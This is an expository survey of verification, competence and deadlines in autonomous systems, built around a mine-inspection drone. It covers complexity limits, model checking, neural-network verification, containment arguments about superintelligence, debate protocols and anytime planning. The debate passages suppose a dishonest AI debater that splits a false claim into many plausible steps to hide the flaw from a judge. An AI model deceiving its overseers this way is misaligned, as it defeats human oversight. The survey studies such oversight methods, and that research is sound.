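# Verification, Competence and Timely Decisions in Autonomous Systems: Why They Get Harder with Scale

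## What has to be verified, judged and decided, and what scale means

An autonomous system is a machine or program that receives a goal from people and decides how to reach it with little human intervention. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones, warehouse robots and language-model agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools such as a web browser or a database. Before people can rely on such a system, someone has to show that it meets its requirements, find out which tasks it can do reliably, and make sure it decides in time for its decisions to be useful. Computer scientists have worked on all three problems for decades, largely in separate fields.

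Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) distinguish autonomy from automation by the machine's surroundings rather than its intelligence in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a consensus paper from a working group of the engineers' association IEEE. The group counts a robot in an assembly plant as automated, even if it works alone and cleverly, because its owners control its environment so tightly that they can predict everything it will do.

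### One drone, three questions

Suppose a drone loses the radio link to its pilot while inspecting a newly blasted mine tunnel, and has two seconds to choose between finishing the scan and flying back. The time is short because the tunnel is about ten metres wide and the drone, at three metres a second, covers six metres in two seconds.

The choice is invented, but the drone has a real counterpart. *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal et al., 2024) describes a return function developed for it. When the link fails, this drone always heads home, with no choice to make. Nobody can fetch it, because the new tunnels are unsafe for people, and it should not just land where it is, because a damaged battery could ignite methane or coal dust. Satellite navigation does not reach underground, and flights last 15 minutes at most. The first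 version of the software recorded the pilot's commands, then tried to invert them in reverse order. This should take the drone back along a path that was clear on the way out, but rock may have fallen since, or dust in the rotors may have pushed the drone off course.

*Does the drone meet its specification?* A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For example, Ryan and colleagues required the return function to detect objects in its path and change course. They also required a drone that can find no path to try to reach the nearest survey marker, hover there, and land if the link stays dead and its operating time runs out. Verification means establishing, by proof, analysis or testing, that the system meets its specification. Validation means establishing that the specification is what users and the world need. The mine project had problems with both.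 In simulation, the drone at first failed to meet its specification because a logic error in the model of its software kept it from reversing its commands. The simulated drone also drifted, so it could have hit a wall even if it had replayed its commands perfectly. This validation problem strengthened the team's case for requiring the drone to locate itself by markers and landmarks.

*Is the drone competent in this tunnel?* Competence is the ability to do a kind of task reliably under stated conditions. These operating conditions are the range of environments and tasks for which the designers built the system, usually called the operational design domain in driving. For the mine, Ryan and colleagues described a main corridor 30 to 35 feet by 10 to 15 feet, uneven floors and walls, occasional rockfall, and reflective markers on the corridor roof but none in the side tunnels. Engineers can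 use this description to decide what to test, but the drone can't use it to determine whether it can still cope with the dust in front of it at a given moment.

*Does the decision come in time?* A deadline is the moment after which a decision loses much or all of its value. If a drone will reach a wall in three seconds, even a perfect route home is useless if it takes four seconds to compute. The simulation of the mine drone left out the time the onboard computer takes to respond to commands, so even a flawless simulated flight was no evidence that the real drone would act in time.

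A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. For example, engineers may want to prove that the drone never comes within half a metre of a wall. A sound but incomplete tool may return "unknown" for a safe controller, which creates more work for the engineers. An unsound tool may report a proof for a controller that hits the wall.

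### Competence and single performances

One good flight or one crash would not settle whether a system is competent. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who does well by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that cannot answer a test in the required format, although the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show the relevant ability. As an example of performance without competence, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, imagine a delivery vehicle that drives correctly between two posts set barely wider apart than itself, but only because it has misclassified one of them.

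An engineer can rarely inspect the underlying capacity directly, so must rely heavily on repeated trials. *Just aware enough* (2026) also treats reliability as what distinguishes a genuine ability from an isolated success. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of language-model agents. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on every task in two benchmarks, one with 165 general-assistant tasks and one with 26 customer-service tasks. If *p* is the share of the five runs in which an agent solves a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure is meant to capture how predictable an agent is, independent of its skill.

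Consistency was low across all the models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Two benchmarks, each with one set of connecting software, are a narrow base for a claim about agents in general, as the paper acknowledges, but the arithmetic behind the concern still holds. An agent that solves a task in 80% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 99.97% of the time, but all five times only 33% of the time. The first figure matters to someone who can pick the best of five drafts, while the second matters to the drone's owner, who needs every attempt to succeed.

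### What a worst-case result says

Whether a tool or a planner can finish before a deadline depends on how its work grows with the size of the problem. A worst-case complexity result bounds that growth for the hardest problem of each size. A method that needs *n*² steps finishes a problem of size 60 in 3,600 steps. One that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10¹⁸, which is 36 years at a billion steps a second. Theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by how the time or memory they need grows. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a power of *n*. NP contains those where it can check a proposed justification for a "yes" in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. PSPACE contains those that it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. NEXP resembles NP, but allows exponential time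 for the check. Each class contains the ones before it. Theorists have proved that NEXP is strictly larger than NP, and most believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved that. Even if they are right, a hardness result only rules out a method that is fast on every input, and the tunnels that a drone actually meets may be among the easy inputs.

### Kinds of scale

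"Scale" covers several quantities that can grow independently of one another.

| Kind of scale | How to count it | In the mine |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | Combinations of values that the system's variables can take | Position, speed, battery charge and software mode |
| Variety of environment | Distinct situations within the operating conditions | Tunnel shapes, dust, draughts, fallen rock |
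| Size of learned model | Parameters, the numbers that training sets | A neural network that finds obstacles in camera images |
| Length of task | Steps, or hours of skilled human work | One flight, or a week-long survey |
| Number of agents | Systems that act in the same place | One drone, or a fleet in one corridor |
| Rate of decisions | Decisions per second | One choice within two seconds |

Several of these multiply. Three drones with a thousand states each have a billion joint states. This exponential growth in the number of states with the number of components is called state explosion. Conditions and events in the environment can also combine in exponentially many ways, as Harel and colleagues point out. Twenty conditions that are each either present or absent already make more than a million combinations. Errors also compound over the length of a task. An agent that gets each step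 right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without error about 37% of the time, if its errors are independent and it cannot repair them.

### Why the goals compete

If sensing and turning together take 0.7 of the two seconds, 1.3 seconds remain for working out routes and checking them. If the drone needs 0.1 seconds to work out a route and 0.3 to check it against the specification, it can work out and check three routes, or work out thirteen without checking any. An anytime algorithm, which returns a better answer the longer it runs, makes this tradeoff more gradual but doesn't remove it. Engineers can also do the checking before the flight, when there is no deadline, but then they have to cover every tunnel the drone might enter instead of just the one it is in.

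More detailed reasoning also takes time. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a June 2024 workshop with 30 participants, describes a trade-off between representing space and time in detail and making decisions soon enough. How much this matters depends on the task. Among the report's eleven case studies are a decision-support system for hospital triage, which has fairly relaxed time limits, and a fire-fighting drone, which has to reason about its distance from the flames and how fast it can reach them.

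As systems scale, evidence runs short as well as time. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) separates a system's level of autonomy, or how far it does without people, from its scope, or how much it can do. A vacuum cleaner that only crosses a room and avoids the furniture has a narrower scope than one that also plans its cleaning around its owner's day. Widening the scope may bring in tasks that the system cannot do alone. It also leaves fewer tests for each situation the system has to handle. Suppose that a team can run 1,000 test flights. With ten kinds of tunnel, it gets 100 flights in each, and if all 100 succeed, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate in that kind of tunnel is below about 3%. With a hundred kinds, it gets ten flights in each, and if all ten succeed, it can only be 95% confident that the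 rate is below about 26%.

### Uncertainty, context and learned components

Leahy and colleagues name two main difficulties, uncertainty and context. They worry most about uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge. Engineers often verify a system against a model of its surroundings, and they cannot model what they do not know about. The surroundings may also change later, sometimes because of the system itself. Engineers cannot rely on experience to fill the gap, because a requirement such as fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways would take so long to confirm on the road that people would be using an unverified system throughout. So engineers break the requirement down into demands on sensors, brakes and control software, and then have to show that meeting these demands meets the original requirement.

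Context covers the legal, ethical and social side of a decision. Designers used to settle these matters in advance, outside the verification process. Once a system makes its own decisions, whether it behaves lawfully or considerately depends on what it does in the circumstances, so engineers have to verify that it meets these expectations. The expectations are hard to write down precisely because people expect one another to act "reasonably", and nobody has a general specification of what that means.

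Farrell and colleagues add that the difficulty of verification also depends on a system's components. Symbolic components work with explicit rules, goals and beliefs, which makes them more transparent and easier to verify, but learned components, such as neural networks, usually scale better to messy input like camera images. The triage system in their case studies applies rules that clinicians specified, so that clinicians can examine its reasoning. An underwater vehicle that follows pipes uses neural networks to interpret sonar, a task for which rules are much harder to write by hand. Some systems combine both kinds of component, and Farrell and colleagues regard the reliability of these hybrids as an open problem.

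Opaque learning explains only part of the difficulty. Harel and colleagues argue that many of the challenges would remain even if researchers solved every open problem of machine learning, or if engineers used no learning at all, because the world would be just as unpredictable. The mine drone is a small example. Its first return function was a list of inverted commands and used no learning, but drift and falling rock still threatened it. These papers record expert judgement and do not measure how much each difficulty contributes to actual failures.

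### Kinds of evidence

A mathematical proof can cover every behaviour of its subject, which is usually a component or a simplified model. Complexity theorems set worst-case limits that apply to all methods. Competitions between verification tools show which shared problems the tools can solve within a time limit, and reports from large projects show how much labour a proof of real software takes.

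Simulation can test situations that are too dangerous or too rare to stage, but it leaves out whatever the simulator does not model. The mine simulator had no collision detection for the tunnel walls and no draughts, and its runs were not repeatable. Systematic test methods try to choose better situations to test. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) proposes one for a mine drone that generates diverse test cases and monitors for safety violations as they happen. Physical trials test the real machine in a real place, but seldom in the worst one. Ryan and colleagues could not reproduce the mine's harsh conditions in their test space, and extensive flights in the mine itself would have disrupted its work. Field records come from actual use and can yield failure rates, but only for the conditions that occurred. Controlled experiments can isolate one cause, such as a warning signal or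 a confidence score. An accident investigation can explain a single failure in great detail but cannot show how common it is.

A proof about a planner, a thousand simulated flights and a month of service may not all concern the same property. Farrell and colleagues list how to combine such evidence into one defensible argument among the field's unsolved problems.

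## What complexity theory says about verification

No verifier can be sound, complete and certain to finish for every program and specification. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Suppose a checker always answered this question correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. D loops forever if the checker's answer is "stops", and stops at once if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is therefore wrong about D when D runs on its own text, so no such checker exists.

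The result carries over to safety. Suppose a drone's software runs a harmless program T and flies the drone into a wall if and only if T stops. A tool that could always predict collisions could then tell whether any such T stops, which would solve the halting problem. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised this by proving that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that a tool can easily check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

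Both theorems assume that programs have unlimited memory and time, that the verifier must handle any program, and that it must always return a correct yes or no. The theorems no longer apply if engineers drop any one of these assumptions. The third doesn't hold for the drone's verifier, which sometimes returns "unknown".

### The containment argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies these theorems to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. The paper defines containment as a control program that stops the agent from acting when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. This requires predicting harm, and the paper proves that no algorithm can do that for all programs, using the same construction as the drone example with "harm humans" in place of the wall. The paper then assumes that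 a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program it receives as input. Predicting what the machine will do on every input would then mean predicting what every program will do, which is impossible.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected to the last assumption. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved. Similarly, engineers can prove properties of a particular program, and can write it to make the proof easier. They could also build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

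Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that restricted programs would be useless for the hardest problems, such as epidemics and climate change, because a system that works on them must be written in a general programming language and take the state of the world as input. But although nobody can analyse some of the programs a general language allows, others are simple enough to verify. Whether engineers can build a very capable system that they can also verify is an open question, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle it.

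Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that, at best, any check for harm will have a small but positive error rate. This is true only of a check that must always give a verdict. A stricter control program could block every program it cannot prove safe. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would block many harmless ones, perhaps including every useful one.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building systems only from parts and operations with proven properties. A feed-forward neural network, which passes data through its layers once, always stops because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has L bits, a tool could in principle verify it by testing all 2^L inputs. This is infeasible in practice because even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^3010 possible values. As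 an alternative that needs less computation, the paper suggests a filter that checks each output as it appears and replaces a bad one with a harmless default. Someone must then define "bad" in a program and find a default that is always harmless. Hovering, for example, would not be a safe default for the mine drone once its battery ran low.

Agents bring back the original difficulty, because a language model that writes one answer of limited length always stops, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may not. Approving each output also doesn't guarantee what a thousand approved outputs will do together. Melo and colleagues propose capping the number of steps so that the agent always stops.

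The title of the published version of the paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), claims too much, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe on every input, even if the program always halts. For example, a program could read a number n, run another program T for n steps, and return an unsafe output if T has stopped by then and a safe one otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on every input exactly if T never stops, which no algorithm can determine in general. To make verification decidable, designers also have to limit the size of the input.

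Gumbau Mezquita objects that even a perfect check of a finite machine does not cover what the machine becomes after it modifies itself. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which implies that no algorithm can confirm every statement of first-order logic that is true in all finite structures, so no general tool can certify finite hardware of every size at once. He also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its certificate automatically. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, and its main result again concerns arbitrary programs and arbitrary changes. Designers could allow only changes that come with a checked proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such restrictions are available but counts them as a loss of generality. His disagreement with CSER is therefore mostly about how much useful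 ability designers would have to give up.

### State explosion in finite systems

Real computers have finite memory, so a tool could in principle visit every state. Model checking does this for a model of the system and returns a path to a bad state if there is one. Ten components with ten states each have 10^10 joint states, which a tool that visits a million states a second covers in under three hours. Twenty such components have 10^20, which would take the same tool about three million years. Deciding whether a group of components can reach a bad joint state is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

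In the lecture *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality*, Edmund Clarke said that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case, but that clever methods can verify systems with astronomical numbers of states. These methods rely on particular kinds of structure. Donaldson (2026), who worked mainly on formal methods for about twelve years before turning to randomised testing, describes what happens when that structure is missing.

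Symbolic methods represent a whole set of states by a formula or diagram instead of listing them. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of tests on single bits, with identical parts merged. Its size can depend heavily on the order of the tests. For example, the set of states in which two 32-bit numbers are equal has about four billion members. A diagram that tests the bits in matching pairs needs only 98 nodes, because it only has to track whether all the pairs so far have matched. A diagram that tests all of the first number before the second needs a separate node for each of the first number's four billion values. For some functions, such as multiplication, every order gives an exponentially large diagram. Other symbolic tools pass formulas to general-purpose solvers, which can be just as sensitive to how a problem is written. Donaldson reports that a proof that used to succeed may fail,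 or run out of time, after someone merely changes the names in a program or the order of its assertions.

Abstraction groups many states into one by leaving out detail. For the mine drone, engineers might replace the exact battery charge with "enough to get home" or "not enough". Counterexample-guided refinement automates the choice of detail:

1. The tool checks a coarse model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more.
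2. If the coarse model cannot reach a bad state, neither can the system, and the proof is complete.
3. If it can, the tool tries to replay the bad path in the detailed system.
4. If the replay works, the tool has found a real error. Otherwise it adds just enough detail to exclude that path and starts again.

This works well when the property depends on only a few facts, but when it depends on nearly everything, the tool ends up rebuilding the original state space. For programs with unbounded numbers, the loop may never end. Suppose a program raises two counters together any number of times, lowers them together until one is zero, and then checks that the other is zero too. The proof needs only the fact that the counters are always equal. A tool may instead derive that they are equal at 1, then at 2, and so on forever.

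Partial-order reduction lets a verification tool explore fewer orderings of steps when their order makes no difference. If ten drones each take one reading, they can do so in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 joint states. As long as no reading affects another drone or the property being checked, the tool can explore a single order with 11 states. It cannot do this when the drones compete for the same stretch of corridor, because the first to enter changes what the others can do. Even in favourable cases, according to Donaldson, the reduced number of states usually still grows exponentially with the number of components.

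Symmetry reduction treats states as equivalent if they differ only in which of several identical components is in which state. If ten interchangeable components have ten states each, the tool only has to track how many components are in each state, which cuts 10^10 joint states to 92,378. If the same components form a ring in which each one interacts with its neighbours, only rotations leave the system unchanged, and about a billion states remain. If every component has a different role, symmetry reduction does not reduce the number of states.

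Compositional proof avoids building the joint state space. In an assume-guarantee argument, engineers prove that each component meets its guarantee as long as its surroundings meet theirs. If there are ten components with ten states each, and ten states are enough to summarise each component's surroundings, the tool checks 100 combined states per component, or 1,000 in total. The guarantees may depend on one another. For example, the drone's planner may keep its speed low if the position estimate is accurate, while the estimate is accurate if the speed is low. The argument is sound if each component meets its guarantee at every step provided that the other met its own at all earlier steps, because then neither can be the first to fail. The savings disappear when components interact so closely that the summary of the surroundings is nearly as large as the surroundings themselves.

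*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher et al., 2018) separates the part of a system that makes decisions from the part that controls its motion. It proves that the decision-maker, a program with explicit beliefs and goals, never chooses an option it believes is bad, whatever combination of sensor reports it receives. The method can then check one agent at a time and combine the results by deduction. The proof does not cover physical effects, so a drone that mistook a dusty wall for open space could hit it without violating the guarantee.

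### Verification times for connected neural controllers

For a long line of vehicles, engineers want string stability, which means that a disturbance such as sudden braking does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, prove it compositionally for neural controllers. They train a function V for each agent that measures how far the agent is from its desired state. A verifier then checks that

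V_i(next step) ≤ Σ_j γ_ij V_j(now) + ψ|d_i|,

where the sum covers agent i and its neighbours, d_i is the outside disturbance, and ψ limits its effect. The weights γ_ij must add up to at most 1 − ε for each agent, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. Apart from new disturbances, the largest V in the group then shrinks by at least the fraction ε at every step, however many agents there are.

Each inequality involves only one agent and its neighbours. If two agents have the same dynamics, controller and arrangement of neighbours, they can share a certificate, so the verifier needs to check only one of them. The table gives average verification times over three runs.

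| System | Agents | Checking every agent | Checking one agent of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle platoon | 10 | 138 s | 41 s |
| Vehicle platoon | 50 | time-out | 47 s |
| Drone formation | 6 | time-out | 785 s |
| Drone formation | 20 | time-out | 791 s |
| Microgrid | 10 | time-out | 521 s |
| Microgrid | 50 | time-out | 614 s |

A time-out means training and verification together took more than four hours. Training added about 1,070 seconds to the shorter platoon times and about 400 seconds to the times for the other systems.

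Verification times barely grow because the number of different kinds of agent barely grows. A fleet of fifty vehicles that all behaved differently would lose most of this gain, though Zhou and colleagues extend the method to some agents whose dynamics vary within a known range. When they added five vehicles to a verified platoon of five, reusing the old certificates cut verification from 236 to 61 seconds. This works only if the original five do not react to the new ones. The networks were small, with three layers and 64 units in each hidden layer, and the systems were simulated. The proof assumes a known limit on how sharply the real dynamics can change.

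### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

Even a single network can be hard to verify. Most results concern networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether such a network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is in NP and at least as hard as any other problem in NP. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a formula true. A clause looks like "a or not-b or c".

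A simplified version of the reduction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
2. For the clause "a or not-b or c", the network computes s = a + (1 − b) + c and then y = 1 − ReLU(1 − s). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, y is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. It never exceeds 1.
3. An input of one half would be neither true nor false. For each input x, the network therefore also computes ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), which reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1.
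4. The network adds up all these values.

The sum reaches m + n/2 exactly when some choice makes every clause true. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the sum stays below this value could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and so every other problem in NP. The translation takes little computation because the network needs only m + 2n ReLUs.

The problem is also in NP. If the on/off pattern of the ReLUs is given, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether any input with that pattern violates the property. The difficulty is the number of possible patterns, about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the resulting choice between complete verifiers, which take exponential time in the worst case, and incomplete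 ones, which run in polynomial time but may return "unknown".

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, linear constraints on inputs and outputs, and a single pass through the network. It does not directly cover a controller that repeatedly acts on the world, or the rounding errors of a real processor.

### Finding an answer and checking it

A violating input is a certificate, which means evidence that is easy to check however hard it was to find. Anyone can check it by running the network on it once. Safety has no such certificate, because a proof that no violating input exists may have to deal with exponentially many patterns. Most theorists expect that no proof format would make all such proofs short, though nobody has proved this. The functions V for vehicles and drones are also certificates, but checking them takes a lot of computation. The times in the table are for these checks.

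Formal proofs show the same asymmetry. Finding one may take years, but a proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. It does not matter who wrote the proof, so people can use proofs from a language model they do not trust. Donaldson thinks this could finally let formal methods scale, and reports that models became markedly better at proving things in late 2025. A checked proof still shows only that the theorem follows from its definitions, so people have to make sure the theorem describes the system they care about.

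An interactive proof lets a verifier with little time check a claim whose written proof would be far too long to read. Suppose a prover claims that a formula with 100 variables has exactly K solutions. Counting them one by one could take 2^100 steps. The verifier instead turns the formula into a polynomial that is 1 for each solution and 0 for every other assignment, so its values over all assignments should sum to K.

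The prover sends a polynomial g in the first variable, supposedly the sum over the other 99. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = K, picks a random number r, and requires the prover to justify the value g(r) in the same way, one variable at a time. After 100 rounds, the verifier evaluates the original polynomial once. A prover who lied about K has to send a wrong g to pass the check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so a random r almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than 2^100, the greatest possible number of solutions, because with a smaller prime a false K could equal the true count modulo that prime. If the degree is 300 and the prime is 2^127 − 1, the verifier accepts a false K with a probability below one in 10^33.

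Building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. The theorem requires a precise mathematical claim and random numbers that the prover cannot predict, and it allows the prover unlimited computing power.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, extend the idea to questions that a person has to judge. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides which argued better. A judge with polynomial time can check a single adviser's certificates for problems in NP, but can settle any question in PSPACE with the help of two perfect debaters. Similarly, a claim that White can force a win in chess concerns an enormous tree of possible games, but if both players are perfect, a judge only has to watch one game. The PSPACE result assumes perfect play and a judge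 who makes no mistake about the final position. In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when two debaters chose them. The debaters could not lie about the pixels, which made the judge's work much easier than a person's would be.

Perfect play in a debate may need an infeasible amount of computation, so an honest debater could lose because defending the truth takes too much computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent who can use exponentially many. One side writes out a long argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge examines that step. For this to work, the right answer must follow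 from an argument of polynomial length, made of steps that a person can judge. If people's judgements vary at random, small changes in how often they give each answer must not greatly affect the result.

A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into a hundred plausible steps, one of which must be wrong even though neither side can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this with two systems. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a probability that it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues there. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, so it does not need to find the flaw. The guarantee requires stable arguments, meaning that small errors in many of the probabilities do not change the conclusion. A long mathematical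 proof may fail this condition, because a single false step invalidates it.

### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-completeness doesn't show how common the hard inputs are. Random 3-SAT formulas with few clauses per variable usually have solutions that simple methods find. The hardest ones have around 4.3 clauses per variable, a ratio at which about half have a solution. Formulas from engineering are not random, and solvers often handle very large ones. Trained networks are not random either, so an engineer can't use the theorem to predict whether a particular one will take a second or a century to verify. A problem in P can also take too long to solve. For example, a method that needs n^10 steps takes about 19 years for n = 60 at a billion steps a second.

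All these results also concern a mathematical model of the system, and a faster algorithm would not make that model more faithful. Joseph Sifakis, who shared the Turing Award for model checking, told *Communications of the ACM* that nobody knew how to build faithful models of software together with the hardware it runs on.

Undecidable problems can still have solvable instances. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of prediction with programs that have only five states. Nobody had proved that about 40 of these would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Some six-state programs remain open. One of them, known as Antihydra, stops only if a simple sequence of numbers behaves in a way that mathematicians consider extremely unlikely but nobody has ruled out.

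## Deciding before a deadline in theory and in timed trials

Complexity theory shows limits on planning as well as on verification. The standard model of planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action. The planner looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

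If a drone's sensors always revealed the exact state, its planner could use backward induction. It would find the best action in every state with one step left, use the values of those actions to find the best action with two steps left, and so on. For 1,000 states, two actions and five steps, this takes at most about ten million multiplications. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the finite-horizon problem is P-complete. It is therefore in P, and a way to solve it dramatically faster on many processors would give a way to do so for every other problem in P. But the time is polynomial in the number of states, so state explosion affects planners too.

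In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent's observations give it incomplete information about the state, so its best action may depend on everything it has observed so far. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. In the decentralised version, several agents work for one shared reward, but each has only its own observations. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that this version is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. Since NEXP is strictly larger than P, no polynomial-time method can solve every decentralised problem. Most theorists believe the same is true for a single agent with partial observations, but it has not been proved.

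Suppose a drone chooses between two actions at each of five steps, and receives one of two observations between steps. A deterministic policy must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations. There is one empty sequence at the first step, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 sequences at the later steps. That makes 31 sequences and 2^31 policies, or about two billion. Two such drones have 2^62 pairs of policies. A computer that evaluates a billion policies or pairs a second would take about two seconds to evaluate every policy for one drone, and 146 years to evaluate every pair for two. With a sixth step, evaluating one drone's policies would take 292 years.

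Practical planners avoid listing policies. A single agent can condense its past observations into a belief, which is a probability for each state, and plan from that. Two drones have no shared belief because neither has the other's observations. If a radio link passed on every observation immediately, the pair would be equivalent to a single agent with more actions and observations, but the mine drone has to make its decision while its link is down.

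These results concern the best possible policy in the worst case. Engineers who need a decision within two seconds can accept a policy that is good but not optimal. They can also compute a policy before the flight so that the drone only has to look up its action.

### When to stop planning

Dean and Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). To use such an algorithm well, engineers measure its performance profile, which is the expected quality of its answer after each amount of computing time. The planner should keep computing as long as the expected improvement from the next stretch exceeds the loss caused by the delay.

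The drone in the first section's example had 1.3 seconds to plan. Suppose every 0.2 seconds of planning brings it closer to a wall and lowers its chance of getting home by three percentage points, whichever route it picks.

| Planning time | Chance of getting home by the best route so far, ignoring delay | Loss from delay | Net chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 60% | 3 points | 57% |
| 0.4 s | 78% | 6 points | 72% |
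| 0.6 s | 87% | 9 points | 78% |
| 0.8 s | 91% | 12 points | 79% |
| 1.0 s | 93% | 15 points | 78% |
| 1.2 s | 94% | 18 points | 76% |

At 0.6 seconds, the next stretch adds four points and subtracts three, so the planner continues. At 0.8 seconds, the next stretch adds two and subtracts three, so the planner stops with half a second left. If each stretch subtracted six points, the planner would stop at 0.6 seconds.

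This rule finds the best stopping time if the improvements keep shrinking and each extra second of delay does at least as much harm as the one before. If a planner would make no progress for a while and then find a much better route, the rule stops it too soon. In *Monitoring and Control of Anytime Algorithms* (2001), Hansen and Zilberstein deal with such cases by treating the stopping decision as a Markov decision process, whose state is the plan's current quality and the elapsed time. They solve it in advance, so the planner only has to look up whether to continue. The profile still has to fit the problem. If engineers measured it in clear tunnels, the drone may stop planning too early in a dusty one.

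Some planning methods must be given their time limit at the start and return nothing useful before it. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) showed how to make them interruptible. The drone runs the method with a limit of 0.1 seconds, then 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, and keeps the latest finished answer. An interruption is worst just before a run ends. Just before the fourth run ends, for example, almost 1.5 seconds have passed, and the latest answer comes from the 0.4-second run. The ratio is about 3.75, and it stays below four however long the doubling continues, so the interruptible version needs at most four times as long to produce an equally good answer. Later work proved that no other schedule can guarantee a smaller factor on a single processor.

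### The value of a computation

A performance profile treats planning as one process that runs for a longer or shorter time. Metareasoning, or reasoning about what to reason about, also covers which computation to do next. *Principles of Metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) defines the value of a computation as the expected gain from any change it makes to the chosen action, minus the loss from the time it takes. A computation that cannot change the action therefore has no positive value, even if it produces new information.

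Suppose the drone's best route has an 80% chance of success and a second route has 70%. A closer look at the second route has a one in four chance of raising its estimate to 94%, and otherwise lowers it to 62%. The drone would switch only in the first case, where it gains 14 points, so looking adds 3.5 points on average. Delay loses three points per 0.2 seconds, so a look that takes 0.3 seconds loses 4.5 points, and the drone should fly immediately. A look that takes 0.2 seconds would be worthwhile because it loses only three points.

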